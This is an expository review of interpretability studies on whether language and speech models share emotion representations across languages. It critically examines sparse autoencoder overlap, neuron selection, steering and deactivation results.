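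## Sparse emotion features in English and Chinese

English and Chinese are unrelated and use different scripts, so comparing them is a harder test of shared emotion representations than comparing Indo-European languages. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues gave single words in both languages to the instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B and recorded which sparse autoencoder features became active. The journal version, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (2026), concludes that the models' emotion geometry "generalizes across languages". The results show some sharing, but much of it may be shared word meaning rather than anything specific to emotion.

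### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it's hard to say what it represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to describe a model's activations in more readable units, called features. It takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list $z$, with one entry per feature. It then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

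$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ in activation space, and $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. Training favours reconstructing the activation accurately with few active features. In the Gemma SAEs, the function $\sigma$ sets an entry to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), only hundreds of the 10,000 to 100,000 features in a dictionary are active at once.

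An SAE might rebuild the activation for "dread" from a feature for fear, a feature for English nouns and many others. If 恐惧, a Chinese word for fear, activates the same fear feature, the two languages share it. Researchers can then compare languages by comparing lists of feature numbers.

The Gemma SAEs come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release by Google DeepMind that covers every layer of the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and includes SAEs for the instruct version of the 9B model. Wu and colleagues used SAEs at about a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. At each depth they used a narrow dictionary (16,384 features for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama) and a wide one (131,072 for both). Their main analyses use layer 9 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, where replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's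 predictions least.

### From word associations to an emotion space

The researchers started with 26 emotions from a psychological list, including nostalgia, awkwardness and awe, and left out sexual desire to avoid sensitive output. For each emotion they collected words from Small World of Words, a project that shows people a cue word and asks for three associated words. For joy, for example, they took the answers people gave to "joy" and the cues that people answered with "joy". This produced about 290 words per emotion in English and 241 in Chinese.

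They then ran the words through the model and kept up to ten per emotion whose features were most similar to those of the emotion label. For joy, these words include "joyful" and "joyous". Each emotion's subspace includes every feature that was active for at least one of its chosen words. The 26 subspaces together make up the language's emotion space.

This rule is very inclusive because a feature counts however weakly it responds. At layer 9 of Gemma with the narrow dictionary, an English emotion has 1,277 features on average, and the whole English space has 8,249, half of the dictionary. At most 260 words in total activated these features. Each feature in the space belongs to four emotions on average (26 × 1,277 / 8,249). Many of these features probably respond to something other than emotion, such as part of speech or a word standing alone.

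Some of the Chinese labels are also loose translations. The label for disgust, 厌烦, is closer in meaning to "fed up", and the label for entrapment, 陷阱, means "trap". The features for these emotions could differ between the languages even in a model with perfectly shared emotion representations.

Wu and colleagues also compressed each language's features into three dimensions and found that all three correlated significantly with human valence and arousal ratings. But the compression method, CEBRA, uses the emotion labels during training, and a map that separates joy words from sadness words will almost inevitably correlate with valence. They also made a separate map for each language, so the result doesn't show whether the two languages share features.

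### How much do the two spaces overlap?

At layer 9 of Gemma, the English space has 8,249 of the 16,384 features and the Chinese space has 7,947. Two sets of this size must overlap substantially even if someone picks them at random, because each contains about half of the dictionary. The expected number of shared features is

$$\frac{8{,}249 \times 7{,}947}{16{,}384} \approx 4{,}001$$

The English and Chinese spaces share 5,662 features. About 71% of the Chinese features are also in the English space, compared with 50% by chance, and the Jaccard index is 0.54, compared with 0.33. The overlap is clear but modest, at 1.4 times the chance level.

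Even this comparison may be too favourable, because it assumes that any of the 16,384 features could have entered either space. Some features may respond only to things like computer code or the end of a long paragraph, and no isolated word would activate them. If 11,578 features could respond to isolated words, two random picks from those would share 5,662 features, the same number as observed. The English and Chinese spaces already contain 10,534 different features between them, so 11,578 is not an extreme assumption. The total overlap at this layer could therefore arise without any sharing specific to emotion. Repeating the procedure with 260 words for furniture, weather and tools would show how much overlap to expect from ordinary vocabulary, but Wu and colleagues don't describe such a control.

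The overlap for individual emotions is somewhat better evidence. An emotion's English and Chinese subspaces share 485 features on average, compared with 105 for random sets of the same sizes. Random sets are again a weak baseline, because features that respond to many words will appear in almost every subspace. If each of the 5,662 shared features belonged to an average number of emotions (4.0 of 26 in English and 4.4 in Chinese), two different emotions, such as English fear and Chinese joy, would share about 150 features. The true figure is probably higher, since features used in both languages are likely to be the ones that respond most broadly. The researchers report the overlap only for matching emotions, so it's unclear how much of it is specific to each emotion.

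The results also vary a lot with the layer and the SAE:

| Model and layer | Shared features, narrow SAE (expected by chance) | Jaccard | Shared features, wide SAE (expected by chance) | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 5,662 (4,001) | 0.54 | 6,854 (2,356) | 0.24 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 2,899 (1,063) | 0.53 | 5,352 (653) | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 31 | 754 (186) | 0.26 | 525 (32) | 0.14 |
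| Llama, layer 7 | 7,860 (3,783) | 0.54 | 6,991 (1,689) | 0.30 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 5,089 (2,291) | 0.41 | 5,041 (1,146) | 0.25 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 1,765 (555) | 0.26 | 1,690 (292) | 0.16 |

The counts of shared features come from the supplement to the preprint, and the chance levels and Jaccard indices follow from its figures. (The supplement labels the wide Gemma dictionary "32k", but the text gives 131,072 features. The larger number is more plausible, because with 32,768 features the overlap at layer 9 would be well below chance.)

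With the narrow SAEs, the Jaccard index falls by half between the earliest and latest of the three layers in both models, as one would expect if later layers prepare words in a particular language. But the ratio of actual to expected overlap rises over the same layers, from 1.4 to 4.1 in Gemma, because the spaces shrink and random sets would share very little. Whether sharing declines or grows with depth therefore depends on which measure one uses.

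Dictionary size has a similar effect. At layer 9 of Gemma, the same activations have an index of 0.54 with the narrow SAE and 0.24 with the wide one. A larger dictionary can split a broad feature into several specific ones. For example, a general fear feature might become one feature for English words about fear and another for Chinese words about fear, even though the language model is unchanged.

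### Predicting human ratings

The strongest evidence for sharing comes from a different test. Wu and colleagues used two existing sets of human ratings of valence and arousal, covering 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict these ratings from the SAE features that each word activates. They rescaled both sets of ratings to run from 0 to 1, then tested each predictor on words from the same language and from the other one.

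A tree might predict high valence whenever a certain feature exceeds a threshold. If the tree learned this rule from English words, the rule works on Chinese words only if pleasant Chinese words also activate that feature. The tree's results on Chinese words therefore test cross-lingual transfer, unlike the probe results of Reichman and colleagues, where the probes' training language is unclear.

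The researchers repeated the test with three sets of features: the whole dictionary, the features common to both emotion spaces, and the features in neither space. Their main results were:

- The common features predicted ratings about as well as the whole dictionary, with no significant difference.
- The features in neither space did significantly worse, both within and across languages.
- Prediction across languages worked, but less well than within a language.
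- Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

The pattern was consistent across both models and the SAEs. Wu and colleagues show the correlations in a bar chart, averaged over six SAEs per model, and describe only their order in the text. They tested significance by shuffling the ratings, which gave a correlation threshold of at most 0.01. With thousands of words, even a correlation of 0.02 would pass, so statistical significance is weak evidence of how much emotional information the languages share.

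It's unclear whether the common features did well because they encode emotion, since the researchers describe no control using a random feature set of equal size. Size alone can't explain why the features in neither space did poorly, since at layer 9 of Gemma the narrow SAE has 5,850 of them, slightly more than the 5,662 common ones. But by definition, none of them responded to any of the chosen emotion words in either language. Many may rarely respond to single words at all, which would make them poor predictors of almost any property of a word. A better control would use random features that are active as often as the common ones.

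The comparison also omits the features that appear in only one language's space. These features, 2,587 for English and 2,285 for Chinese at layer 9 of Gemma, are the closest this study comes to isolating what is specific to each language. If the English-only features predicted English ratings well but Chinese ratings badly, that would be evidence of emotion information specific to English. If they predicted both equally well, the boundary between the spaces would mean little.

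### Shared emotion or shared word meaning?

An English-trained predictor could succeed in Chinese without finding any feature for pleasantness. Suppose one SAE feature responds to both "cancer" and the Chinese 癌症. The predictor learns from the English ratings that this feature goes with very low valence, so it correctly predicts a low rating for 癌症. This works because the feature represents the disease in both languages and speakers of both dislike the disease.

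This is a serious possibility because the cross-language test used only words that appear in both sets of ratings. Wu and colleagues report using five-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves as the test set once, but they don't say whether they kept a word out of the training data when its translation was in the test data. If "cancer" was in the training data when 癌症 was in the test data, the predictor could work largely by matching translations and reusing their ratings. Excluding translations would still leave near-synonyms such as "tumour" in the training data. Predicting each Chinese word's rating from the rating of its English translation would be a useful baseline. Training on concrete nouns in one language and testing on emotion words in the other would be a harder test to pass by matching translations.

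Either explanation requires the two languages to share features, so the result is evidence against fully separate representations. It is weaker evidence that the shared features represent emotion.

### Why prediction across languages was weaker

Some of the drop between languages probably comes from differences between the raters. In *Perception of Emotion Across Cultures*, Yi, Xu and Man (2025) collected ratings from 322 native Mandarin speakers for 4,923 Chinese translations of words in the English set. They found that Chinese and English speakers differ in the valence and arousal they perceive. Even for 25 common emotion words, the ratings in the two languages correlate at 0.90 for valence but only 0.70 for arousal. A predictor that perfectly reproduced the Chinese arousal ratings of these words would therefore correlate at only 0.70 with the English ratings.

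Arousal ratings are also noisier within each language. Split-half reliability, which measures how well two halves of the raters agree, is 0.91 for valence and 0.69 for arousal in the English set, and 0.97 and 0.85 in the Chinese set. The advantage of valence therefore partly reflects better data and doesn't by itself show that the models represent valence more clearly. Wu and colleagues likewise mention variation among individuals and languages as a reason arousal is difficult.

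Two technical factors may add to the drop. The within-language tests used the full sets of rated words, while the cross-language tests used only the words in both sets, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Decision trees also depend on thresholds, so a tree trained on English may treat a shared feature as inactive if it is active more weakly for Chinese words than for English ones.

The SAEs could also distort the comparison. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) notes that most SAEs are trained only on English text, and argues that these capture cross-lingual structure and rarer language-specific features poorly. The study trained matching English-only and multilingual SAEs for Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The multilingual SAEs gave better control over which language the model writes in, but the gains were smaller for Llama. The study didn't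 test emotion.

An SAE trained mostly on English could raise or lower the overlap that Wu and colleagues measured. It has few features for purely Chinese patterns, so it must represent Chinese words with features it learned from English. This would raise the overlap and leave whatever is distinctively Chinese in the reconstruction error. But the SAE might also miss features that both languages use, which would lower the overlap. Reporting the reconstruction error separately for English and Chinese words would help readers judge the first problem.

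Script is another possible cause of apparent language differences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of features. Some of the features found only in Chinese may therefore respond to Chinese characters rather than to the language itself. Running the model on the same words in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, would separate the effect of script from that of language.

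### Steering with selected features

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the models write. Each emotion's subspace contains many irrelevant features, so they selected the most important ones using non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a table of non-negative numbers into a few recurring patterns. For fear in English, this reduced 986 features to 45. Across six basic emotions, they kept about 40 features on average in Gemma but only about four in Llama. They then summed the selected features' directions, multiplied the result by a steering strength, and added it to the activation of every prompt token.

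In the larger of two experiments, the models wrote one sentence for each of 400 neutral English words, at steering strengths from 0 to 20. A separate classifier trained to recognise emotions in English scored the sentences. In both models, the score for the target emotion rose steadily with steering strength, while the scores for other emotions and for neutral generally fell. The features therefore influence emotional expression in English. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the steering strengths among the sentences. They describe no comparison with random features, which would show whether the choice of features mattered.

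The other experiment covered all 26 emotions in Gemma and included Chinese, but the evidence consists of individual examples. ChatGPT-4o wrote questions about emotional situations, and the researchers steered Gemma's answers towards a different emotion. One Chinese prompt describes an athlete who has just won against all odds. Steered towards sadness, Gemma wrote that it felt hollow and without hope. But when the researchers steered a Nobel laureate's speech towards confusion, Gemma wrote about loneliness and pain. Steering in English also sometimes missed the target emotion. A customer who should have become amused at missing a sale was instead "disappointed, but trying to stay optimistic".

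These examples do not establish transfer between languages. As described, the procedure uses a separate vector for each language, so the Chinese examples would not test whether an English vector can change Chinese output. According to the caption above the Chinese examples, the vectors come from the English emotion space, but this caption closely repeats the wording of the English one and may be a copying error. Even if it is correct, there are only three Chinese examples, and one of them missed its target.

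## Emotion neurons and how far they overlap between languages

The overlap of sparse features depends partly on the dictionary that researchers choose, whereas neurons are units of the model itself. Two studies from 2026 looked for emotion neurons separately in each language and compared the results, one in a text classifier and the other in models that take speech as input. In the speech models, the sets for two languages usually share less than a fifth of their neurons, yet neurons found in one language often affect emotion recognition in another as much as that language's own neurons do.

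### A classifier trained on English and tested in four other languages

XLM-R base is a model that processes text in 100 languages but does not generate it. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) studied a version further trained only on English texts labelled as joy, love, anger, fear, sadness or neutral. They ran it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian texts with the same labels.

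For each text, the researchers recorded the activation at layer 11 of 12 for a marker at the start, which the classifier uses to choose a label. This activation has 768 numbers, and they counted each one as a neuron. They rescaled every neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each language, which removes differences between languages in the neuron's average activation.

The average activations for one emotion in one language form a profile of 768 values. The rank correlation between profiles was 0.94 for Dutch and Slovenian, 0.90 for Dutch and Japanese, 0.84 for Arabic and Slovenian, and 0.77 for Arabic and Dutch. Singh and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how closely the languages are related. Japanese doesn't fit, and they suggest that it resembles Dutch because XLM-R was trained on a lot of text in both languages. The Dutch–Slovenian correlation is only 0.04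 higher than the Dutch–Japanese one, though they write that it "far exceeds" it. Four languages are too few to separate the effect of relatedness from that of the amount of training text. The classifier also performs worst on Arabic, which has the two lowest of these correlations.

The set-up probably explains part of the similarity. Layer 11 is close to the output, and training on English labels shaped it to separate the six classes. The same classifier labels every language, so it can correctly label a Slovenian text as joyful only if the activation resembles that of joyful English texts in the ways the classifier uses. Repeating the measurement on XLM-R before emotion training would show how much of the similarity already existed.

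These correlations, like the centroid cosines of Reichman and colleagues, lack a baseline from mismatched emotions, such as Dutch joy and Slovenian sadness. If many texts are neutral, the averages for all emotional labels may differ from the overall mean in a similar way. In that case, joy in one language would also correlate with sadness in another.

The classifier isn't very accurate. Its macro-F1, an average over labels of a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.346 for Arabic, 0.420 for Japanese, 0.433 for Dutch and 0.439 for Slovenian. Random guessing would score at most about 0.17. The classifier was trained on EXALT, a collection of labelled tweets. In a competition on EXALT, a simple XLM-R classifier scored 0.448 and the best team scored 0.630 (Maladry, Singh and Lefever, 2024, *Findings of the WASSA 2024 EXALT Shared Task on Explainability*). These scores are not directly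 comparable with the ones above because the competition's test set contained Dutch, Russian, Spanish, English and French tweets.

The model's low accuracy also affects the profiles. Singh and colleagues probably grouped texts by their human labels. If so, the profile for fear includes many texts that the model misclassified. Fear is a particular concern because it was by far the rarest label in the 2024 data.

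The data have one clear advantage over those of Reichman and colleagues, who compared Hindi stories with German plays. Maladry and colleagues collected tweets in every language by searching for common function words, which avoids selecting particular topics or emotions. If the newer test sets follow the same procedure, genre stays roughly constant across languages. This is hard to check because LT3 Ghent University's *Dataset Card for EXALT-v1* lists the competition's five languages but not Arabic, Japanese or Slovenian.

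### Polyglot and monolingual neurons

Singh and colleagues call a neuron polyglot if its average activation for an emotion exceeds 0.5 in all four languages, and monolingual if it is high in only one. Activations are rescaled, so 0.5 means half a standard deviation above the neuron's average for that language. About 15% of emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot and 35% were monolingual. The researchers describe the remaining half as weakly active, but their definitions mean it also includes any neurons that pass the threshold in two or three languages.

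Slovenian had 13 monolingual neurons, Japanese had 98 and Arabic had 111. The paper gives no figure for Dutch. If the percentages refer to all 768 neurons, 35% is about 269, which would leave about 47 for Dutch.

Singh and colleagues conclude that Slovenian relies on shared representations because it has little training data and resembles English, whereas Japanese and Arabic need more neurons of their own. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that few neurons can count as monolingual for Slovenian, because they must not be high in Dutch, and the Dutch and Slovenian profiles are nearly the same. Since the counts depend on which other languages are in the sample, adding Korean might likewise lower the Japanese count without any change in how the model represents Japanese.

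The threshold is arbitrary as well. A neuron that averages 0.52 in Arabic and 0.48 in the other three languages counts as monolingual, although it behaves almost identically in all four. Raising the three lower averages by 0.04 would make it polyglot. The definition also ignores neurons that are consistently low for an emotion, which can be just as informative.

A rough chance level helps with interpreting the percentages. Suppose that 30% of neurons pass the threshold for a given emotion in each language, independently of the other languages. The shares that pass in all four languages and in exactly one are then

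$$0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%, \qquad 4 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^3 \approx 41\%$$

With six emotions, about 5% of neurons would pass by chance in all four languages for at least one emotion. On these assumptions, a 15% share of polyglot neurons is well above chance, which is some evidence that languages share emotion representations. But a 35% share of monolingual neurons is weak evidence of language-specific representations, since unrelated noise could produce a similar share.

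The researchers found polyglot neurons more often for fear and joy than for love, which they connect with the idea from psychology that basic emotions vary less between cultures. They did not publish the counts. They also did not change any neuron's activity, so it's unclear whether the classifier uses the polyglot neurons. They name this as a next step.

### Scoring neurons in speech models

*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and colleagues as showing that emotion neurons found in one language "fail to generalize" to others. That is stronger than the original conclusion. Singh and colleagues describe a "dual nature", with both shared and language-specific neurons, and call the representation of sadness broadly shared. They also never tested whether neurons found in one language work in another. Another paper with three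 of the same authors, *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gives a more accurate summary, that such neurons "may not always transfer".

Zhao and colleagues did test transfer, using four open models that take speech as input and answer in text: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They searched for neurons in eight languages (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu) and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing only. For each clip, the model chose among anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. The researchers shuffled the answer letters for every clip so that a preference for one letter could not favour any emotion.

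Their neurons are different units from those in XLM-R. Each layer of these models contains a feed-forward block with thousands of units, and each unit has a gate that controls its contribution. Using only clips that the model had labelled correctly, the researchers measured $P_n^{(\ell,e)}$, the share of token positions at which the gate of neuron $n$ is positive for emotion $e$ in language $\ell$. The neuron's score for its most frequent emotion is the margin over the runner-up:

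$$s_n = P_n^{\text{highest}} - P_n^{\text{second highest}}$$

A neuron scores above zero only for the emotion in which it is most often active. For example, a neuron active at 40% of positions in angry clips, 28% in fearful ones, and less often in the rest scores 0.12 for anger (0.40 − 0.28) and zero for every other emotion. For each language and emotion, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 0.5% of all neurons.

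The score used to select emotion neurons greatly affects which neurons are found. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026), an earlier study of English speech, compared several scores by switching off the neurons each one selected. With the margin score, accuracy on the matching emotion fell by 12 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy on other emotions hardly changed. Switching off random sets of the same size changed accuracy by about half a point or less. In Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the neurons that were simply most active for an emotion lowered accuracy by about 35 points on matching and other emotions alike. Those neurons are evidently important for the task in general, so a high overlap between languages in such a set would be weak evidence that the languages share emotion neurons.

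### How small is an overlap of 0.10?

The Jaccard index between the sets for two languages was mostly below 0.10, with occasional pairs reaching 0.15 or 0.16. This sounds close to no overlap, but the chance level is far lower. If two sets each contain a random fraction $r$ of all neurons, they share a fraction $r^2$ and together cover $2r - r^2$, so the expected index is about

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{r^2}{2r - r^2} = \frac{r}{2-r} = \frac{0.005}{1.995} \approx 0.0025$$

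When the sets have equal size, an index of $J$ means that each shares a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of its neurons with the other:

| Jaccard index | Share of each set that is common to both | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 20 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 40 |
| 0.16 | 28% | 64 |

In a model with 500,000 neurons, for example, each set would contain 2,500. Two random sets would share about 12 neurons, while two sets with an index of 0.10 would share about 455.

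Random sets are a lenient baseline, as they were for sparse features. A neuron whose gate is almost always positive, or almost never, cannot have a large margin between emotions. If only a tenth of all neurons varied enough to be selected, each set would be 5% of those, and the expected index would rise to 0.026. An index of 0.10 would then be only four times chance. Comparing mismatched emotions, such as English anger and Urdu sadness, would be more informative. The multilingual study describes no such comparison, but Zhao, Sun and colleagues made one between speech and photographs of faces. That overlap was also sparse, but it was consistently higher for matching emotions than for mismatched ones.

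The comparison also lacks an upper limit. Even two samples of English clips would not give identical sets of neurons, because scores vary between samples and small changes move neurons across the 0.5% cutoff. An index of 0.10 between languages would look quite high if two English samples had an index of 0.3, but low if they had an index of 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues also correlated the scores of all neurons between languages. The rank correlations were mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio and reached about 0.6 in MiniCPM-o. These correlations are consistent with the small overlap of the top sets, although the researchers contrast the two results. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 would give top sets with only about 3% of their neurons in common, and a correlation of 0.6 would give about 15%. (Real scores are not bell-shaped, since most are zero.)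 A strict cutoff turns a moderate correlation into a small overlap, and for a similar reason two languages can have similar emotion directions even though different neurons score highest.

In tests with English and Mandarin clips, using more than about 50 correctly labelled examples per emotion from the same language did not increase the effect of intervening on the neurons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the range of languages, rather than the number of clips, limits the search. The plateau fits that view, but it would also appear if the limit were the range of speakers and recording conditions in each corpus.

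### Three ways to pool languages

Zhao and colleagues combined the evidence from all eight languages in three ways to find neurons that work across them. One method, overlap fusion, standardises the scores within each language, judges each neuron by its lowest score, and requires it to prefer the same emotion in every language. Another, joint fusion, treats all the clips as one dataset and adds up the counts of positive gates before computing any score, so languages with more tokens have more influence.

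The researchers' preferred method, consistency-regularised fusion, takes the average standardised score and subtracts a penalty for variation between languages:

$$s_n^{\text{CR}} = \mu_n - \lambda\,\sigma_n$$

Here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's scores over the languages, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The following two invented neurons show how much the method and the penalty matter:

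| Scores in three languages | Overlap fusion | Penalty λ = 0.3 | Penalty λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0 | 3.02 | 0.73 |

Overlap fusion scores the neuron that behaves the same in every language much higher than the second neuron. With a penalty of 0.3, the two neurons score almost the same, even though the second has no emotion preference in one language.

The main experiments used a penalty of 0.3 because small penalties gave the strongest effects. The effects were much weaker above about 1, and at 3 they were close to those of random neurons. Overlap fusion was usually the weakest method. The gains from pooling therefore come mostly from averaging over languages rather than from requiring consistency. The researchers had a mathematical reason to expect this, because they measure success as the average effect over languages, and a neuron's average score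 is the best guide to its average effect. A large penalty also removes neurons whose scores vary only because a language has few usable clips, and it favours neurons that are uniformly weak.

### The language-invariant share

Zhao and colleagues then estimated how much of the neurons' response to emotion is common to all languages. They split the activity of each neuron into separate parts:

$$P^{(\ell,e)} = m + u^{(\ell)} + b^{(e)} + \gamma^{(\ell,e)} + \varepsilon^{(\ell,e)}$$

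Here $m$ is the neuron's baseline activation, and $u^{(\ell)}$ is how much more or less active the neuron is in language $\ell$, whatever the emotion. The effect of emotion $e$ that is the same in every language is $b^{(e)}$. The interaction $\gamma^{(\ell,e)}$ is the part of the response to emotion $e$ that is specific to language $\ell$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In the mixed case from the first section, $b$ corresponds to the shared component and $\gamma$ to the language-specific remainder.

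Consider an invented neuron that distinguishes anger from sadness in English but not in Urdu:

| | Anger | Sadness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Urdu | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The baseline is 0.35 and the language effect is ±0.05. Averaged over the two languages, anger lies 0.08 above the baseline and sadness 0.08 below it, so $b$ is ±0.08. What remains is also ±0.08, positive for English anger and Urdu sadness and negative for the other two cells. The invariant share compares the sizes of the squared effects, and here it is

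$$\frac{b^2}{b^2+\gamma^2} = \frac{0.0064}{0.0064+0.0064} = 0.5$$

before the corrections that the researchers make for noise and for the number of languages and emotions. The example also shows that "invariant" means the average effect over languages. A neuron can have a sizeable invariant part even if it ignores emotion completely in one of them.

The invariant share was 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio and 0.59 in MiniCPM-o. The remaining 41% to 70% is specific to individual languages or to their recordings. Correcting for noise changed the shares by at most 0.03, so small samples probably do not explain most of the language-specific part.

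These figures apply only to the top 0.5% of neurons after pooling all languages. Neurons are in that group because their average response is strong, which is what the invariant effect measures. The share is therefore probably lower among neurons chosen from a single language.

MiniCPM-o's invariant share for fear, 0.72, is the highest for any emotion in any model, but it is also the least reliable figure because the model labelled only 36 fear clips correctly, none of them in Arabic or Polish. It labelled 99% of neutral clips correctly but fewer than 1% of fearful ones, mainly because it answered "neutral" so often.

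### Switching the neurons off and strengthening them

The researchers either deactivated the selected neurons by setting their gates to zero or steered them by multiplying the gates by 1.5. For each emotion, they measured how much accuracy changed when they intervened on its own neurons, then subtracted the average change when they intervened on the neurons of other emotions. If deactivating the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry clips by 12 points, and deactivating those for other emotions lowers it by an average of 2, the result is −10. Deactivation should therefore give negative numbers and steering positive ones.

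The following results are for French, German, Persian and Russian, the languages that played no part in choosing neurons. "Pooled" means the set from consistency-regularised fusion, and accuracy is the average over all twelve languages before any intervention (guessing would give 20%):

| Model | Accuracy | Deactivation, best single-language set | Deactivation, pooled | Steering, best single-language set | Steering, pooled |
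|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 46% | −5.6 (English) | −9.9 | +2.7 (English) | +4.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 56% | −15.0 (Urdu) | −19.3 | +5.2 (Urdu) | +6.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 30% | −9.5 (Mandarin) | −9.5 | +5.5 (Mandarin) | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 29% | −6.8 (English) | −7.9 | +4.0 (Mandarin) | +3.6 |

The pooled set of neurons usually works better than the best of eight single-language sets, even though picking the best one after seeing the results favours the single-language sets. Because these effects appear in languages from which the researchers took no neurons, they are good evidence that the models use some of the same neurons for emotion in different languages.

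The main exception is steering in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the Mandarin set has a slightly larger effect than the pooled one. Zhao and colleagues point out that Qwen has the lowest invariant share, so there is less common structure for pooling to capture. This is plausible, but the difference is only 0.3 points, and the effects vary by about one point between languages. The other models also don't follow this pattern. Pooling barely improved deactivation in MiniCPM-o, which has the highest invariant share. Zhao and colleagues do not treat the share as a predictor of how much pooling helps.

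Switching off a single language's set of emotion neurons usually did not affect that language most. Across the four models and eight languages, a language's own set had the strongest effect in only 6 of 32 cases, and four would be expected if the match between languages made no difference. This is evidence against each language relying on its own emotion neurons, because its own set should then have a much larger effect than the other seven. In Kimi-Audio, for example, switching off the Bengali set changed the Bengali result by −13.4, but switching off the English set changed it by −16.9. Switching off the Arabic set changed the Arabic result by −6.5, compared with −16.9 for the Italian set.

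Matching a set's language to the test language may still help, since differences in quality between the sets could hide the benefit. The Arabic set was weak almost everywhere, while the English and Urdu sets were strong in most models. But a set's source language clearly mattered more than whether it matched the test language. This is difficult to reconcile with fully separate representations, even though the sets share few neurons.

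The results also give little support to a simple English-centred account. English neurons transferred well, but Mandarin neurons transferred better in MiniCPM-o, and neurons for Urdu, which Zhao and colleagues count as a low-resource language, transferred better in Kimi-Audio. When they removed one language at a time from the pool, no single language explained the gains, and leaving out a low-resource language also weakened the results. An English-centred space could still exist, since neurons identified with Urdu clips might belong to a representation that the model learned mostly from English.

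Anger, happiness and sadness had the largest effects, and fear and neutral the smallest. However, neutral and fear had the highest invariant shares, averaging 0.52 and 0.50 over the models, compared with 0.41 to 0.43 for the others. This suggests that larger effects do not indicate more universal representations. The researchers attribute the differences in effect size to the models' accuracy. Deactivating neurons cannot make a model much worse at recognising fear if it almost never recognises fear. A model that answers "neutral" by default may not need any neutral neurons to do so.

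### One corpus per language

The study uses only one collection of recordings per language. The English clips come from podcasts and the Mandarin clips are also naturalistic, but the Italian clips are acted. A difference between English and Italian neurons may therefore reflect the difference between naturalistic and acted emotion, or between microphones or groups of speakers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a later analysis they found that the language-specific responses followed the type of recording at least as closely as the relatedness of the languages.

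The earlier English-only study shows that changing the corpus can matter even when the language stays the same. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman used one of three English speech collections to find emotion neurons, then switched those neurons off while testing on another collection. In Qwen2.5-Omni, many still had the largest effect on the matching emotion, but transfer was uneven and sometimes worked better in one direction than the other. Neutral was the least stable category. They did not report how many neurons the English collections had in common. An overlap index near 0.10 between two English collections would mean that changing the language adds little to the effect of changing the recordings.

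The 41% to 70% of the response that is not invariant is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the language-specific part in these neurons. The invariant part is less affected, because an effect that persists across different languages and different recordings is unlikely to come from one corpus. The researchers note that separating the two influences would require at least one language with both acted and spontaneous recordings.

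### Do the results carry over to text?

Speech contains signs of emotion that text lacks. An angry voice is often loud and tense whatever the language, so a speech model could use the same anger neurons across languages by responding to sound alone. In many acted collections, actors say neutral sentences in different tones, so the words contain no emotional information. Emotion neurons could therefore overlap more between languages in speech models than in text models, which have to connect different words for the same emotion.

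There is some evidence that the neurons respond to more than sound. They are in the part of the model that also processes text and produces the answer, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that some of them also affect emotion recognition in pictures. Switching off neurons chosen from speech impaired recognition of the matching emotion in faces more than recognition of other emotions, and switching off neurons chosen from faces had the same effect on speech. But in both tasks the model chooses among the same emotion words, so the shared neurons might help select the answer rather than represent the emotion. The study did not test emotional text.

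The closest comparison in text covers concepts in general, not just emotions. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) examined BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model released in 2022. They took English sentences for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and machine-translated them into the other languages. For each concept and language, they selected the 500 neurons that best separated sentences containing the concept from other sentences. That is about half a percent of the model's feed-forward units, close to the cutoff in the speech study.

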